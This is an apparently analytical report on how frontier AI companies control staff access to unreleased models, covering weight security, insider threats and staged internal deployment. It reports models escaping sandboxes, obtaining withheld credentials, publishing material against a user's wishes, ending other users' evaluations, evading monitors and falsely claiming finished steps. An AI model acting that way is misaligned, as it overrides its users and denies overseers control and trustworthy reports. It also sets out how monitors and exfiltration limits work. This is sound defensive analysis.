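There is also a good argument for the new arrangement. The Next Web acknowledges that warnings sent to a central risk team can be filed and forgotten, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may get a faster response. OpenAI restricted Astra in August, after the reported change, which is some evidence that the process still worked, although the company has not said who made the decision.

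### Seven companies compared

The table lists the policies that METR compared in December 2025 and OpenAI's later governance framework. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, so the other six rows may not match the current rules. The third column shows whether METR found conditions for halting development, which matters because a policy that can only stop a release may leave staff free to use the model.

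| Company and policy | What triggers stronger safeguards | Can it halt development? | Confirmed provisions on internal use, approval and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* 2 and *Frontier Governance Framework* | High or Critical capability; risk tiers in the second document | Yes | Covers large-scale internal use of High cyber models, and other internal use in some cases. Leadership decides on the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Authorised personnel only |
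| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | A Capability Threshold, matched to Required Safeguards | Yes | None confirmed |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | A Critical Capability Level | Yes | Safety reviews extend to some large internal deployments. Approver and staff not confirmed |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | A low, medium, high or critical rating | Yes | None confirmed |
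| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | How far the model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Yes | Only a core research team may use a high-risk model. Approver not confirmed |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | A Critical Capability Threshold | METR lists no such condition | None confirmed |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Numerical thresholds and metrics | METR lists no such condition | None confirmed |

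"None confirmed" leaves open whether the company has a rule on staff access and, if it does, whether it has kept that rule secret. All seven policies include some form of internal or external oversight and a commitment to protect model weights, but protecting the weights does not determine who may send requests to the model.

The companies' triggers look similar but work differently. METR quotes Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Microsoft also considers who receives the help, and rates a model high if it gives meaningful help to a moderately skilled person with a known weapon or to an expert with a new one. Meta considers whether the model would uniquely enable a disaster, so a model might pass if other tools offered the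 same help. xAI relies much more on scores in standard tests, which are easier to check but depend on the test covering the right danger.

Meta's 2025 framework came closer than most to an actual access rule. It limited a high-risk model to a core research team. The framework defined risk by how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic plan, so a dangerous test result directly reduced the number of people who could use the model. But the framework did not define who belonged to the core team or whether a product group could join it. The strength of the restriction depends on those details, because one internal tool at Meta can serve several apps.

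Google DeepMind already reviewed the safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough, before external launches of models that had reached certain thresholds. In 2025 it extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in AI research, recognising that a model can be dangerous even when only staff can use it. But reviewing only large deployments misses small groups with unusually powerful access, where the fewest colleagues are watching. The reviews would complement Meta's limit on who gets a model by checking whether wide use is safe. Either policy could change in a later version of the company's framework.

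### Thresholds describe models, but access concerns people

A capability threshold gives a model one rating, but an access decision also depends on who wants to use the model, with what tools and for what purpose. Suppose a company receives three internal requests for the same model, which is rated High in cybersecurity. A security engineer wants to look for flaws in the company's browser on an isolated machine. A product team wants an agent that can change live services. A contractor wants the helpful-only version to study its refusals. Each request could go wrong in a different way and calls for a different control.

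In Bell–LaPadula terms, the framework sets the AI model's classification level, and the risk area is something like a compartment. Neither establishes that a particular person currently needs the model, so a company that uses the threshold as its whole access policy is checking clearance but not need-to-know.

The frameworks take some account of tools. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability refers to a model with tools attached, and the company reported Astra's test results for a version with special cybersecurity access, not the one ordinary customers use. A rating for one setup may therefore be wrong for an internal product that adds code execution or removes a filter.

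OpenAI also varies customers' access according to who they are. It planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It makes the model refuse more requests from accounts that it considers higher risk. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the staff who may have access only as "authorized personnel". OpenAI may also grade internal access by user and purpose, but it has described its scheme for outsiders in much more detail.

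Another limitation is that the frameworks focus on very large harms. A threshold of thousands of casualties is a poor guide to whether an employee might use a model to read colleagues' messages or tamper with one set of training data. OpenAI says that its other safeguards cover lesser harms. Most insider incidents would be of that kind, so the frameworks, which are the easiest documents for the public to read, cover the least common cases.

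The July break-in is the strongest evidence that a model's grade is not enough to determine what controls it needs. The models became dangerous in a particular setting, where they were working on hacking tasks and could reach a shared software service, which they turned into a message board and a route to the internet. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which would mean that its models were less well controlled in this test than in those products.

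Thresholds are still useful because they give a company a reason to act that a product team can't easily dismiss, and outsiders can compare them with published test results. A framework that listed every permitted person, tool and purpose would be out of date within weeks and might help an attacker choose whom to target. Thresholds work better when they set the minimum safeguards and how senior the approver must be, while a separate system checks each user's current task and each program's permissions.

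Under its August changes, OpenAI applies its strictest security to all work involving Astra and to all other cyber-related work, whichever model is used. Its monitoring rule for training and evaluations depends on both the model's capability and whether it has tools. OpenAI announced no comparable rule about which employees may start such work.

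## Protecting model weights from insiders

In all seven policies compared above, the company commits to protecting model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* is the usual standard for judging that protection. The research organisation RAND (2024) wrote it after interviewing more than 30 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as guessing a password, bribing an employee or staging an armed break-in, and set out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

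### RAND's five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures that affect staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Only relevant groups of employees have access, and the company logs it |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and the company checks for stray copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Caps on how many people can reach the weights, approval by two people, and tools that make copying hard |
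| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Weights sit in physically separate systems, and hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, with supervision for everyone who enters |

Each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide, not a certificate. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of detailed requirements for that level, followed in 2026.

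Protection against insiders begins at SL3, and RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. SL3 covers employees and outside criminals together because defending against either takes a similar investment, but the measures needed for each only partly overlap. A company could therefore have most of the SL3 measures and still be weak against its own staff.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

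RAND's basic advice is to keep a small number of copies in centrally managed places and give few people access to them. At SL2, researchers may still copy weights to another server if the company can find and protect the copy. At SL3, they can't make extra copies. Anyone who needs a full copy, for instance to set up a new data centre, must get approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security.

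The SL3 caps depend on what a person can do with the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a system that limits its output, up to 50 may work on the weights directly inside an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. The caps do not apply to ordinary inference access, so a company could meet them and still let every employee use the model.

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company cuts the number to the low tens. Others thought a cut that deep was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests easing the conflict with better tools that let researchers do their work without being able to copy the weights. One option is a small set of functions that the security team has checked. A researcher who is fine-tuning a model could send in examples and corrections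 and get back only the results. But even a simple function can leak the weights. If it returns the value of a single weight, someone can run it repeatedly until they have them all.

Researchers who need more freedom could run any code in a secure environment that releases very little data. Those who need unlimited output could work in a sealed room with no network connection, where guards stop people from bringing electronic devices in or out. RAND acknowledges that much popular software for debugging and interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, doesn't work under any of these arrangements because it needs full access to the weights. The restrictions would therefore inconvenience safety researchers, among others.

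### Encryption, approval and logs

Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk or an intercepted connection. It does much less against an insider who can obtain the key, and an ordinary computer must decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this risk by using special hardware to shield data from the machine's own administrators during processing. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as the next step, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

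Multi-party approval means that no one person can complete a sensitive action alone. RAND applies it both to copying the weights and to changing the code that guards them, because an engineer who can rewrite the access system could remove the need for approval. RAND also warns that administrators can bypass approval if they can force a code change through or edit the files directly. At SL3, permissions should also expire unless somebody renews them.

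Logs help only if insiders cannot alter them and somebody reads them. At SL2, RAND calls for logs that staff can add to but not edit, and at SL3 for regular checks by people and automatic alerts for odd behaviour, such as a sudden rise in outgoing data. These logs record access to the weights, not what staff ask a model. RAND also suggests planting fake weights on a poorly protected server and raising an alarm if anyone opens them, though many experts consider such traps ineffective.

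### How much time a data limit buys

Weights are very large files, and a model's answers are small. A company can exploit the difference by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the company limits all outgoing data to 10 megabits per second. A thief would need:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18.5 days.

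The same connection could carry roughly 200,000 words of text a second, so a research team that only reads the model's answers would hardly notice the limit. The limit would also slow down a model that tried to copy itself out.

However, the thief may not need the whole file. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief will compress the weights to 4 bits each, since such copies still work fairly well. If the company stores 16 bits per weight, the compressed copy is half a terabyte and takes 4.6 days to transfer. RAND adds that with some model designs, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities. A quarter of the compressed copy would take about 28 hours.

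RAND itself suggests a much stricter limit of less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. For the 2-terabyte model, that is about 5 kilobits per second, some 2,000 times slower than the 10 megabits per second in the example. At the faster rate, nearly 20 complete copies could leave in a year, so that limit works only if someone notices the theft within days. RAND's limit is meant to make the theft impractical even if nobody notices it.

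A limit on how much data each person can remove may still let a group steal a model. RAND illustrates its idea with a monthly allowance of 1 gigabyte per researcher, up to 50 accounts, and a model of 1 terabyte or more. One researcher would need about 20 years to remove a 250-gigabyte compressed copy. Fifty colluding researchers, or one hacker controlling all their accounts, would need five months. The allowances add up to 600 gigabytes a year, far above 1% of a 1-terabyte model, so a company using them would also need to cap the total. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful defence with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and severely disruptive.

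### What companies have disclosed

The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier AI companies as a group at roughly SL3, without scoring them individually, and calls that level too low for the most dangerous internal models. Practice also seems to have been uneven. Lisa Thiergart said in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and model weights, that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A company that does this fails RAND's test for SL2.

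Anthropic has described its controls in more detail than most companies. In October 2024, it listed measures for its stronger security standard, many of which it said were already in place, and it still publishes that list (Anthropic, 2026). The company planned to replace permanent, high-privilege access to weights with temporary access that carried the fewest permissions possible. To get this access, an employee would have to give a reason, confirm the request with a physical security device and get a colleague's approval. Researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights. The plan also included several clearance levels, fake weights as traps, and searches of the premises for listening devices. Anthropic called the plan non-binding, so it is better evidence of the company's intentions than of its current practice.

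Anthropic later added limits on outgoing data. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that the company's February 2026 risk report described enforcing these limits in its network, while SL4 calls for limits built into the hardware. An insider who administers the network may be able to change a software setting, but would have to replace a cable or a device to get around a physical limit.

OpenAI lists encryption in storage and in transit, multi-party approval, and detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights. It also runs models in closed environments that block most outgoing connections by default. In a statement about international partnerships, OpenAI promises that nobody will gain access to its models or intellectual property without its direct approval. It has not published how many people have that approval.

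The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI practised "information tenting". While the company was developing the model later released as o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared office space. The newspaper also reported offline systems for sensitive technology and fingerprint scanners on some doors. It linked the tighter security to fears of foreign spying and to the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which OpenAI accused of copying its models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* does not mention tenting, so this reporting is the public evidence for it.

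Tenting protects ideas about how to train a model, which the controls on weights can't do. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that such an idea is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone may be able to pass it on in a short conversation. Limits on outgoing data wouldn't stop that. But tenting also means that colleagues outside the tent can't spot a mistake or raise a safety concern about a project they don't know about.

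Google DeepMind's framework refers to RAND's levels when it recommends security for its thresholds, but recommending a level doesn't prove that Google has reached it. No large developer appears to have published how many employees can copy its weights, so outsiders can't check whether any of them meets RAND's caps on that number.

### How insiders have taken secrets

Other industries have studied dishonest employees for much longer than the AI industry has. RAND recommends the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, from the CERT security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The guide treats the problem as one for managers as much as engineers. Alongside least privilege and the separation of duties, it recommends watching for trouble from hiring onwards, handling grievances early and closing accounts promptly when people leave. CERT found that employees who steal intellectual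 property often do so in the weeks around their resignation. RAND also cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, describes ten common errors. The first is the belief that serious insider problems happen only in other organisations. Others include relying on background checks and assuming that insiders never conspire, as two of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards did when they killed her in 1984.

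A nuclear theft illustrates how an insider might evade limits on outgoing data. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian nuclear research plant, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months, each time taking little enough to pass as normal loss in the plant's accounts. An employee who knows what triggers a data alarm can similarly stay below the threshold, so companies have reason to track each person's total outgoing data over months as well as its speed.

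At Google, Linwei Ding, whose convictions for stealing trade secrets survived the August 2026 ruling, also used a method that drew little attention. According to prosecutors' 2024 indictment, he spent about a year copying text from confidential files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office in the United States while he was in China, which made him appear to be at work. The files were much smaller than a set of model weights, so a limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him. The false badge scan required a second employee's help, though that person may not have known what Ding was doing.

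In a 2025 lawsuit, xAI alleged that an engineer copied confidential files about its Grok models days before he resigned to join OpenAI. If the allegation is true, it fits CERT's finding about resignations.

Outsiders can also exploit access that a company gives to others. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model, through a contractor's access. This happened on the day Anthropic opened the model to a limited set of partners. The group used the model, but the reports do not suggest that it obtained the weights, so controls on copying them would have made no difference.

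Insiders can expose as much data through carelessness as through theft. RAND cites a 2023 incident in which AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, 19 times the size of the model in the example above, through a badly configured system.

### Why the number of people matters

Suppose each person with access has a chance p of acting badly in a given year, and that one person's behaviour tells us nothing about another's. Among n people, the chance of at least one bad actor is

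1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

and the chance of at least two, enough to defeat two-person approval if they cooperate, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of being a bad actor, the chance of at least one bad actor is 4.9% among 50 people and 99.3% among 5,000. The chance of at least two is about 0.12% among 50 people and 96% among 5,000. Among the 20 people whom RAND would let copy weights, the chance is about 2% for at least one and 0.02% for at least two. The 0.1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate for AI companies, but the calculation shows why a multi-product company can't rely on trust alone if thousands of staff can reach the weights.

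The weakest assumption is that insiders turn dishonest independently of one another. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, for example, assassinated her together. A dishonest employee may recruit a friend, and a round of layoffs or a scandal may turn many people against the company at once. The table keeps each person's average starting risk at 0.1% a year and changes only how those risks are connected.

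| Assumption | 50 people: at least one | 50 people: at least two | 5,000 people: at least one | 5,000 people: at least two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone acts independently | 4.9% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 96% |
| A lone bad actor has a 10% chance of recruiting a colleague | 4.9% | 0.6% | 99.3% | 96% |
| All the risk falls in one bad year out of ten, when p is 1% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 10% | 10% |

For the small group, either kind of connection makes a pair of bad actors at least five times as likely. Two-person approval is therefore weaker than in the simple calculation, especially in a close team whose members approve each other's requests. For the large group, concentrating the risk in one year makes most years safe, but there would almost certainly be several bad actors at once in the bad year.

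The 96% figure overstates the risk in one respect, because two dishonest people among 5,000 may never meet. If the system picks the approver at random and each bad actor makes one request a year, the chance that any of those requests reaches another bad actor is only about 0.5%. Random selection is an easy improvement, as long as a refused request raises an alarm and the requester can't keep trying until the system picks a complicit approver.

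Honest approvers can also fail. If a busy colleague approves 5% of bad requests without looking closely, the yearly chance that a lone thief among 50 people succeeds is about 0.24%, twice the chance that the group contains two bad actors. A shorter access list also helps here if approvers receive fewer requests and have time to read them, and it leaves fewer accounts for an outside hacker to take over.

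### The insiders Anthropic excluded

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the group of insiders that its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard had to protect against. The standard covers theft of model weights and is part of the stronger safeguards that Anthropic applied to models above certain thresholds, including the CBRN-3 weapons threshold described earlier. An earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

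The policy defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, so the word is misleading. The term covers anyone who has permanent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 required protection from "basic" insiders, who had no such access and would first have to break into those systems, but not from sophisticated ones. RAND's SL3 does not exempt sophisticated insiders, so a company can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

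Anthropic gave a separate reason for each danger. The biological threat that concerned it was many people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to result from a jailbreak, which talks the model out of its safeguards, than from theft, and said the few employees able to steal the weights added little risk. For models that can automate junior research work, it worried mainly that a model could sabotage the company from inside, which requires no theft.

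Critics replied that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exclusion covered. If "systems that process model weights" includes most research tools, the exclusion could cover a large share of the technical staff. Organised criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, and ASL-3 was still supposed to stop them. The critics also noted that less careful developers would have a reason to pay for a stolen copy of a model able to automate research. Employees can judge security well by asking how they would steal the weights themselves, but they have weaker grounds to complain if the standard excludes them.

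Anthropic's argument about biology holds for an employee who misuses a model alone. It is weaker for an employee who sells or publishes the weights, because a single theft could then give many people a model without safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic said it feared. The argument's overall strength depends largely on how likely such a theft is compared with a jailbreak, and Anthropic published no estimate of this.

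The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place for its new model, Claude Opus 4. The timing also led critics to suspect that the company could not meet the older standard. It may also have been able to meet that standard only with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, and promised to keep improving its protection against insiders. The exclusion narrowed the threats that the company claimed it could withstand, but it did not remove controls such as temporary access and a colleague's approval.

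Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, introducing published roadmaps of safety goals and regular risk reports in version 3.0 in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The company's public notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3 announce no change concerning insiders, so they neither renew nor withdraw the exclusion. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says the roadmap shows a clear gap between Anthropic's present security and its goals for roughly the next year. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the greater transparency of the roadmaps and risk reports, but cautions that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

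Anthropic's 2025 reasons also left out cyberattacks, a danger that has since grown. They covered weapons and automated research, when the company was still deciding whether cyberattacks needed a threshold. The analysis *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that the policy still has no such threshold, even though hacking ability was the biggest cause of changes in that month's risk report, including in its appendix on weight security. A thief could do serious damage with a stolen hacking model even if few others used it, so the argument that a few dishonest employees add little risk is harder to apply to such models.

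## Opening unreleased models to staff in stages

A company has to decide how soon after training a model each group of employees may use it. It can start with the team that trained the model, add a small group of testers, and then open it to the wider staff. The survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, separates "development access", for teams testing the model or developing it further, from "broad deployment", when many teams use it for normal work.

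Giving more staff access to a model exposes more people and systems to its faults, but it also lets the company discover some of them, because 5,000 employees will give the model tasks that 50 testers would not. Opening access in stages limits the damage from faults that appear early, provided that someone is monitoring the model and can withdraw access.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's progress into research, use by employees and public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI said it had held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its standards. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage.

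| | Research | Staff use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tests | Teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out of the isolation | Does the model behave as intended, and can monitors tell when it doesn't? | More safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testers |
| What the model can reach | An isolated environment, with no live internet during training | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | A much wider range of users, tasks and settings |
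| What OpenAI monitors | All activity by frontier models | All activity by frontier models, especially data leaving the company | Most uses, with later investigations across accounts |
| How OpenAI can intervene | An automatic pause if a model reaches the internet, and a central stop system | Filters, and a reviewer that sends risky operations back to the user | Filters, and action against users who misuse the model |

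The largest change comes when a model moves from research to staff use. An isolated model is little help to an employee who wants it to fix live code or search the company's messages, so OpenAI removes most of the isolation at that point and relies more on filters, monitoring and the model's own behaviour. It describes this as a major change in risk. Like the capability thresholds, the stages don't determine which employees need the model.

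### The training team

During research, OpenAI relies on isolation because it doesn't yet trust training alone to keep a model from doing harm. It restricts the model's permissions, runs it in virtual machines that separate it from the host computers, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. 日本時事新聞 lists three reasons for these controls. The model may not have finished its safety training. An experiment can be much larger than ordinary public use, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

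On 20 September 2026, after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the isolation failed and an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

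OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, using a central system called Control Room. The system works even if a researcher has not built a stop function into a program, and if Control Room fails, output from frontier research models stops too. The 35 seconds do not include any delay before the order. In September, most of the delay came after a person had started investigating, so a faster switch would have helped only if that person had been ready and authorised to use it. The automatic pause removes the need for a person to decide in the clearest case, when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

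A model's behaviour in training can also give a warning before other employees use the model. Anthropic used AI tools to review several hundred thousand records from the training of Mythos Preview, according to its *System Card* (2026). In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get round network restrictions, and in about 0.01% it succeeded. In every case Anthropic observed, the model used the access only to complete its task. Anthropic had some concern about such shortcuts before it gave the model to staff, but could not tell how they would carry over to real work.

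### A small group

OpenAI's three stages contain no separate step for a small group of employees, but the company used one for a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and OpenAI then described its internal use as limited and monitored. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access after the model acted outside its permitted limits in ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. Those tests suited shorter tasks, and earlier models had tended to stop and return to the user when they met an obstacle.

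The failures showed a weakness in approving actions one at a time. Each step in a long task can look acceptable while the whole series leads to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that follows the entire series and can pause the session. It also turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

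To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, in July 2026, it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since. Keeping access limited was sensible despite these good results, because the replay covered only failures OpenAI already knew about, and a model can misbehave in new ways.

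When the monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the alarm was false and whether to continue. The user is often waiting for the result and so has a reason to be lenient. This may be acceptable for a clumsy command that can do little damage, but someone with less at stake in the task should review a suspected security breach. That is a good reason for OpenAI's later practice of paging its safety and security teams.

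Anthropic's small-group stage for Mythos Preview was much shorter, lasting 24 hours. The company had previously let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. But Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models that Anthropic kept the first usable version out of internal tools such as Claude Code, its coding agent, while a small group with sole access tested whether the model might damage the company's systems from the inside.

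Specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real requests to the company's coding agents, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do. They found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing goals of its own. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not. The specialists recommended allowing internal use. Research leadership reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block, and the model became available to staff on 24 February 2026.

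As Anthropic describes it, this review tested the model's behaviour, so it controlled when staff got access much more than which staff got it. It would not have excluded an employee who had no particular need for a model that is exceptionally good at hacking.

### General staff use

Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it on 7 April. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues cite this as an example of internal use, which rules designed for public release may not cover. They want developers to write a risk report whenever they give staff a substantially more capable or riskier model, and to argue in it that the model is safe to deploy. The most capable model in Anthropic's latest risk report at the time was Claude Opus 4.6, so for those six weeks staff were using a stronger model than any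 the report had discussed.

Mythos Preview was popular and unusually reliable, so employees gave it broader permissions than earlier models and checked on it less often. Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents. In one, an early version published internal technical material against the user's wishes. In another, a researcher asked it to end one evaluation and it ended similar evaluations for every user. Early versions also obtained login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately kept from them. Nearly all the incidents involved early versions. Anthropic changed the training in response and considers the final version greatly improved, but not completely free of such behavior.

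The 24-hour review missed the most worrying of these behaviours. Anthropic says its automated tests did not imitate very long working sessions well, the worst behaviour was rare, and the one-day deadline encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. The small group also gave the model less varied work than the whole company did. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier versions and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

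A short review would have missed the model's faults simply because they were rare. Anthropic's monitoring later found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs, and unauthorised transfers of data in fewer than 0.0002%. If a fault appears independently in a fraction p of outputs, the formula used earlier for dishonest insiders also gives the chance of seeing it at least once in n outputs. For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/p, which is about 30,000 outputs for a fault that appears in 0.01% of them and 1.5 million for one that appears in 0.0002%. If each employee receives 200 outputs a day, a group of 50 testers would see the more common fault about once a day and the rarer one about once every 50 days. A group of 5,000 would see the rarer fault about twice a day.

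A pilot of a week or two would therefore probably reveal the more common fault if testers gave the model realistic work, but no pilot of reasonable length would reliably reveal the rarer one. General staff use is the first proper test for such rare faults, so monitoring and a way to stop the model have to be ready before it begins. In this case, Anthropic's monitoring worked offline, on records of what the model had already done, so it could detect the unauthorised transfers but not prevent the first ones. Anthropic added protections against them afterwards.

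A company can also learn more from a small pilot by drawing testers from different teams instead of adding more testers. Ten people from ten product teams will bring a wider range of tasks than 50 from one research group. The pilot can include the long and difficult work expected in general use, with less risk, if the company gives the model copies of its data or read-only access to live systems.

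By November 2026, OpenAI required more before general staff use than Anthropic had described in April. It tests for specific failures, such as evading security limits, and replays past work from its coding assistant, Codex, to see how the new model tends to behave. It also tests how easy the model is to monitor, because a model that writes out its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to catch. Employees who use Codex must normally turn on Auto-Review, which assesses risky operations and returns them to the user. These checks overlap, which is useful because each can miss problems the others catch. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed simulated deployment alongside the monitoring of real internal use.

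Both companies have shown that they can withdraw or withhold a model from everyone. OpenAI paused the long-running model, and Anthropic's research leadership controlled the block on Mythos Preview. Neither company says in its account who could withdraw a model from one team but not the others. Being able to do this matters more in a company with many products, where a fault may affect only the team whose tools the model can use. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon do not appear to have published a comparable account of how a particular model reached their staff.

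### Helpful-only models

A helpful-only model should not move through these stages, because companies keep it for research and most staff don't need it. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in some of its risk evaluations, since testers learn little about whether a model could help build a weapon if it refuses to discuss one. The helpful-only version remains just as dangerous even if the ordinary version becomes safe enough for every employee.

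In its winter 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they gave only "time-bound access" to such models, and only to staff who applied with a legitimate research need. Two of the five participating companies selected that safeguard. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer since renamed Z.ai, had selected it in the institute's summer 2025 survey. OpenAI did not confirm it in either survey and instead referred to its answer about the *Preparedness Framework*. The answers don't show who approves an application, how long access lasts or what happens when it ends.

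A workable rule would require researchers to apply for access by naming the model version, the experiment and its expected end date. Someone outside the research team would approve the application. Access would end automatically on that date, and anyone who needed longer would have to apply again. Automatic expiry matters because researchers have little reason to give up access they might want later, and managers may not remember who has it.

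Automatic expiry greatly reduces the number of people with access. Suppose a company approves ten researchers a month and each needs the model for two months. With automatic expiry, about 20 people have access at any time. Without it, and if nobody leaves, 240 people have access after two years. If each person has a 0.1% yearly chance of being a bad actor, the illustrative risk used earlier, the chance that the group includes at least one rises from 2% to 21%. The additional 220 people contribute no extra research because they have finished their experiments.

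Unreleased models are harder to monitor than ordinary ones. An alarm triggered by every request about weapons would go off constantly during legitimate weapons testing, and staff would learn to ignore it. Reviewers can instead compare requests with the approved experiment. Questions about biological viruses from someone studying cyberattacks should then stand out. A researcher who misuses the model within the approved subject will be much harder to detect, so the logs need to include the text of requests and answers.

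Letting a researcher's access expire also doesn't erase what they have already learned or saved. Detailed answers about a weapon remain dangerous after the account closes, so saved copies need restricted storage and their own deletion date.

Outside testers sometimes receive the same kind of access. In the 2026 survey, OpenAI reported giving external evaluators a helpful-only or base model, meaning one without the later training that teaches it to refuse. Google DeepMind instead reported turning off the filters around its model. Evaluators' access normally ends when the tests finish and the company releases the model, but an employee's access continues unless the company sets an end date.

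### Whether outside tests finish first

Cumming (2025) reported in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies took part in the winter 2025 survey. One question was whether outside safety tests had finished before broad internal deployment. OpenAI said they had finished afterwards. Another company said they had finished before, and a third said that some of the most relevant tests, including those for hacking ability, had finished before deployment.

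OpenAI gave the same answer in the 2026 edition, which the Future of Life Institute published in July. One other company again answered "before". The question did not apply to Z.ai, which had commissioned no outside tests of its model. OpenAI therefore began wide staff use before its outside tests ended, but the survey does not show that this is true across the industry. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad staff use.

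The answer "after" may mean only that outside tests finished after staff received the model, even if they started before. OpenAI also explained that evaluators had tested both early versions of GPT-5.5 and the versions it was considering for release. Outsiders who test the final version can't finish before staff begin using an earlier one.

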